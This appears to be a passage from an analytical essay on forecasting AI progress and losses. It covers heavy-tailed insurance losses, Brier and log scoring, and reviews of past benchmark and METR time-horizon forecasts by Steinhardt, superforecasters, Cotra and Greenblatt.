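With a $1 billion limit, the insurer hardly needs to know which distribution is right. If losses are unlimited, pooling risks can increase the insurer's risk. Chen and Wang show that for independent Pareto losses with no finite mean, holding a small share of many risks is worse than holding all of one. In the example, an insurer that swaps one whole risk for a tenth of each of ten similar risks roughly triples its chance of an extremely large loss. A limit on each loss makes the mean finite, so spreading the risk across enough incidents reduces it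 again.

Stress tests don't require a probability. An insurer or government assumes a specific disaster, such as a long outage of a widely used AI service, and checks whether it could cope. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares published estimates of catastrophic cyber losses and suggests that they may differ by no more than a factor of 10 once they use the same definitions. Agreement that close is useful for deciding how much capital to hold, but it may arise partly because the estimates assume similar scenarios. Stress tests also can't cover a disaster that their designers haven't imagined.

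An insurance limit caps what the insurer pays, and the victims or the state bear any losses above it. To limit the harm itself, a developer has to restrict what a model can do, for example how much money an agent can spend or how many systems it can change without human approval. These limits work whatever the shape of the tail, provided they cover failures that happen together. Ten thousand copies of an agent, each able to lose $1 million, can lose $10 billion if an attacker exploits a shared flaw in all of them at once.

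## Checking forecasts against past surprises

Too few large AI losses have occurred to show whether their distribution has a thin or a heavy tail. Capability forecasts are easier to check, because forecasters have published dated predictions since 2021 and many of those dates have passed. Some predictions were badly wrong, but heavier tails would have helped only with certain kinds of error.

### Coverage, direction and score

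The simplest check is coverage, meaning whether about 80% of outcomes fall inside a forecaster's 80% intervals. Short records are weak evidence, though, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who publishes ten such intervals has a 12% chance that six or fewer will contain the outcome.

Coverage doesn't show the direction of a miss, so it helps to also record the signed error, the outcome minus the forecast. If the forecaster published a whole distribution, the outcome's percentile in that distribution is more useful, because percentiles can be compared across forecasts with different units. Over many forecasts, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100.

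A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into one number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Two proper rules for yes-or-no questions are

Brier score = (p − o)²

log score = ln(probability given to what happened)

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A Brier score is better the lower it is, and a log score is better the closer it is to zero.

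The Brier and log scores treat near-impossible events very differently. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, while their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. Thin-tailed and heavy-tailed forecasts differ mainly in these small probabilities, so the log score is better for testing the tail of a forecast.

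For a numerical outcome, the log score uses the forecast's probability density at that outcome. The penalty for a large miss grows with the square of the miss under a normal forecast, but only with its logarithm under a Student-t forecast. The log score's drawback is that one extreme outcome can outweigh years of ordinary ones.

### Too narrow or too low

Two forecasters can have the same coverage and need opposite corrections. In a hypothetical example, both publish 95% intervals from normal distributions, and about a third of outcomes fall outside each forecaster's intervals.

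| What is wrong | Outcomes above the interval | Outcomes below it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are twice as large as the forecaster assumes | 16% | 16% |
| Forecasts are 1.5 standard deviations too low | 32% | 0.03% |

Misses in both directions suggest that the intervals are too narrow, which wider intervals or heavier tails would fix. Repeated misses in one direction suggest that the trend is too low or too high. The second forecaster could restore 95% coverage by making the intervals 60% wider, but the forecasts would still be too low. Even at the best width, a normal forecast with the old centre would typically give outcomes only about 55% of the density that one with a corrected centre would. If the trend's slope is wrong, the misses will also grow each year until outcomes fall outside the wider intervals too.

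### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2025

Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley ran an early test in August 2021. Forecasters on a paid platform, Hypermind, predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecast was 12.7% and the outcome was 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the forecast was 57.1% and the outcome was 68%. Both outcomes were far out in the upper tail of the forecasts. Video recognition also improved faster than forecast, while progress on recognizing images altered to fool a model was slower than forecast.

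The platform caused part of the problem by capping the standard deviation that forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which used software without a cap. The 2022 score on MATH was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026, so the group's distribution may have been wide enough even though its centre was years behind actual progress.

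The MATH result also depended on lucky timing. Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its results came out on the day the question closed. If they had come out a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been too high instead of too low. When progress comes in jumps, the closing date can determine whether a forecast is too high or too low, so one miss is weak evidence of bias.

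*AI forecasting two years in* (2023) gives better evidence from the following year. It covers forecasts that Steinhardt registered in July 2022 for June 2023. The outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again underestimated MMLU by a wide margin. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had publicly warned them that, by his calculation, combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%. Heavier tails would have reduced the penalty for that error, but the forecasters could have avoided much of the error by raising their median.

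The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
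| QuALITY (reading long texts) score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four errors are in the same direction, but the same people erred in the opposite direction on green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Pooling all the questions would show misses in both directions and suggest that the intervals were too narrow, whereas separating them by subject suggests that the forecasters got the slopes of two trends wrong.

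Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it too showed no advantage over the algorithm. This is evidence for smooth trends, although the institute notes that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits such an algorithm.

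By 2025 the bias on benchmarks had become much smaller. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with results at the end of the year. Most of these forecasters were junior AI professionals who expected fast progress.

| Measure | When the survey began, or after o3 where the survey updated it | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
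| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

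The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, but it came just after the year's big surprise, when OpenAI announced that o3 had raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Scores have since risen much further. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part. The best score when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5%. The survey had no question about Tier 4, so this rise can't count as a miss by its forecasters.

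The revenue forecast was the worst in the table, at about half the outcome. On a log scale, roughly half of that error came from an outdated starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The companies' combined revenue rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. A heavier tail would have been a poor way to correct for the outdated figure. The rest of the error came from faster growth than expected.

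The survey also asked about OpenAI's risk levels, which matter more for safety. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Good forecasts of benchmark scores evidently don't guarantee good forecasts of when a developer will raise its risk levels.

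### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours. Cotra explained in March that her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The 20th percentile is 0.68 doublings below the median and the 80th is 0.74 above, so it's reasonable to treat her errors as symmetric in doublings.

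Her 80th percentile of 40 hours is log₂(40/24) = 0.74 doublings above her median of 24 hours. Under a normal distribution, the 80th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations above the median, so one standard deviation is 0.74/0.84 = 0.88 doublings. A horizon of 100 hours is log₂(100/24) = 2.06 doublings above her median, or 2.35 standard deviations, so the chance of reaching at least 100 hours is about 0.9%. Under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the 80th percentile is 0.98 scale units above the median, so one unit is 0.75 doublings. A horizon of 100 hours is then 2.73 units above the median, and the chance of reaching it is 3.6%.

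In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The suite had 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. By March, Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

The latest measurements are closer to the January forecast than to the March guess. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which puts recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about one human working week. If a week is 40 hours, the outcome so far falls at the 80th percentile of the January forecast, 0.74 doublings above the median. The March guess is at least 1.3 doublings too high, although METR could still publish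 a higher figure before the year ends.

The table shows the log score that the January forecast would earn under each distribution, with density measured per doubling.

| Longest horizon reported | Normal | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | −0.79 | −0.72 |
| 40 hours | −1.14 | −1.27 |
| 100 hours | −3.55 | −3.22 |
| 300 hours | −9.44 | −5.07 |

At 40 hours the normal distribution does slightly better than the Student-t, and even at 100 hours the Student-t is only a little better. At around 300 hours, the normal distribution starts to do much worse because of its thin tail.

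The assumed trend mattered more than the choice of distribution. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025. Doubling every 196 days, METR's long-run estimate, would bring that to about 20 hours at the end of 2026. METR's estimate for models since 2023, 131 days, gives 41 hours, and its estimate for models since 2024, 89 days, gives 112 hours. Cotra had noticed that progress might be faster than the long-run trend, and raised her median from just under 20 hours to 24. If she had used 41 hours and kept the same normal spread, the chance of 100 hours would have been 7%, nearly twice what the Student-t gives with the original median.

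The March revision shows the danger of overcorrecting. The Opus 4.6 measurement was very imprecise and, because it was a record, probably too high. Starting from 12 hours and doubling every 131 days gives 68 hours by the end of the year, so a guess above 100 hours also required a faster trend.

METR may not be able to say precisely how accurate either forecast was. In the normal version of the January forecast, about 75% of the probability was above 16 hours, where METR considers its older suite unreliable. The November suite has longer tasks, but the times humans need for them are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler tested a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, a measured 40 hours could mean anything from 17 to 92 hours, or from the 30th to the 99th percentile of the January forecast.

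### Famous theorems and a 20% forecast

AI models proved several famous mathematical results in 2026, but a result counts as a forecasting miss only if somebody had given it a probability beforehand. In January, Cotra forecast ten specific tasks, two in each of five categories. She gave the easier task in each category about an 80% chance and the harder one about 20%, and she reviewed all ten forecasts in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

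The easier mathematical task was to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several AI systems got full marks in July. The harder task was to write, from scratch, a paper publishable in a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, but some people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the papers. Cotra called the forecast ambiguous but said AI had beaten it in spirit.

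That doubt is now hard to sustain. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles this decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. If this counts as success, the forecast's log score is −1.6. A calibrated forecaster should expect one success from five forecasts at 20%.

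Progress was much less dramatic outside mathematics. In August, no AI model had organised a 100-guest wedding or matched a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2. Cotra judged logistics and video to be roughly on schedule and games somewhat ahead, and estimated that milestones overall were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. This is a shift in the centre of the forecasts, visible only because the list included tasks that AI models were still failing.

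### Fast progress that didn't arrive

Some forecasters have allowed for a jump that did not come. Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and several had completed training runs much larger than GPT-4's. In his August review, he found no very large jump. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but the data also fit a single step up at o3 followed by a return to the old rate.

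Greenblatt therefore lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. Growth at that rate from GPT-5's horizon would give a horizon of 16 to 24 hours by November 2026, depending on which of METR's suites supplies the starting value, which is shorter than the reported working week. He raised that estimate to just under 30% in Redwood Research's 2026 *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

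These errors go in both directions, as did those in Cotra's two forecasts. Both forecasters revised their forecasts after a few months of data, then missed in the opposite direction. This pattern is better evidence for wider intervals than the long run of low forecasts on MATH and MMLU. It also suggests that the forecasters gave too much weight to the newest models. Assuming heavy-tailed noise would have reduced that weight.

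Other optimistic forecasts have consistently been too early. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that Elon Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully autonomous driving was about a year away. No choice of tail could have corrected these forecasts, because the predicted date moved back each year. Executives also have reasons to announce early dates regardless of what they believe, so their promises are poor evidence of how well forecasters can do.

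Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 can soon be checked. Greenblatt gave it about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, the result will favour a 6% forecast over a 50% one by less than 2 to 1. Several such failures would be needed to discredit a forecaster who said 50%, but far fewer to discredit one who said 95%.

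### How often older technologies jumped

AI has too short a history to show how often very large jumps occur, so forecasters sometimes turn to other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. A jump of 10 to 100 years is a moderate discontinuity, and one of at least 100 years is a large discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity robust if it clearly departs from the past trend.

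Of the 38 trends in that summary, 20 had at least one moderate or large discontinuity. Requiring a clear earlier trend reduces the number sharply. In an update covering 37 trends, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* counts ten large robust discontinuities and five moderate ones. Another 48 events looked like jumps of at least ten years, but the earlier data were too unclear to confirm this.

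Ten large jumps in 37 trends is a low rate given how long the records are. If each record covered only a century, that would be one large robust jump for every 370 years of data on a single trend. The rate for technology in general is probably lower still, because the researchers chose case studies in which they already suspected a discontinuity.

Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress also makes its size depend on how slow that progress was. AI Impacts (2015) counts Columbus's second voyage, at 5.8 knots, as a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic. It counts the first intercontinental ballistic missile, at about 10,000 knots, as a jump of only about 500 years, because aircraft had already been getting faster.

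For AI, even a moderate discontinuity would be enormous. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the ten years of progress needed to qualify is 18.6 doublings, or growth of about 400,000 times. A model could exceed a one-year forecast by a factor of ten and still be far below that threshold. The jump at Claude Mythos Preview was worth about five months. The AI Impacts rate therefore offers some reassurance about a sudden leap of decades, but almost no information about the jumps of a few months or a year that have upset AI forecasts. Estimating a rate for those would require a count of smaller departures from fast-moving trends, which nobody seems to have made.

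### How surprises get onto the list

People remember surprises and forget forecasts that turned out right. The 2021 contest is famous for its miss on MATH, while few people mention the slow progress on altered images. Reviewing every question in a set can give quite a different impression. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI progress tournament* reports that forecasters only narrowly beat chance, but that their biggest misses followed no clear pattern. Most of the forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they can't show whether misses have become more one-sided since then.

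Benchmarks are a selected group too. Researchers usually create a new one because models already do well on the existing ones. They fill it with tasks that models still fail, and stop using it once models do well on those. Its recorded scores therefore tend to cover the period of fastest improvement. A reader of Steinhardt's review cites LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. A forecaster facing a new benchmark should expect faster gains than the average rate of progress in AI, and allow for a wide range of speeds.

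Many misses also share a cause. The tournament's four AI outcomes all depended on better language models. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. With perfect dependence, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave the least likely outcome. Minerva alone accounts for the 2022 misses by both Hypermind and Samotsvety on MATH. An analyst who treats every missed question as a separate draw from the tail will greatly overestimate how heavy the tail is.

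The misses of 2026 may also have a common cause. In its October assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI assistance. If so, that year's higher horizons, faster mathematics and stronger coding are partly one surprise that forecasters are counting more than once, and they need a new trend to account for it.

Scoring only events that have happened creates a subtler problem. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six AI models to predict when scientific advances would become public. All six models' predictions were too late on average, by 5 to 36 months. But the advances came from work published between January 2024 and March 2026, so the scores left out any correct prediction that a different advance would take until 2030.

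This selection can make even perfect forecasts look too late. Suppose that advances take four years on average, with exponentially distributed waiting times, and that a forecaster who knows this always gives the median, 2.8 years. Within two years, 39% of the advances will have happened, with an average wait of 0.9 years. Anyone who checks only those will conclude that the forecasts were almost two years too late. To avoid this, the analyst has to fix the list of questions in advance and score every one on its closing date, including those about advances that haven't happened yet.
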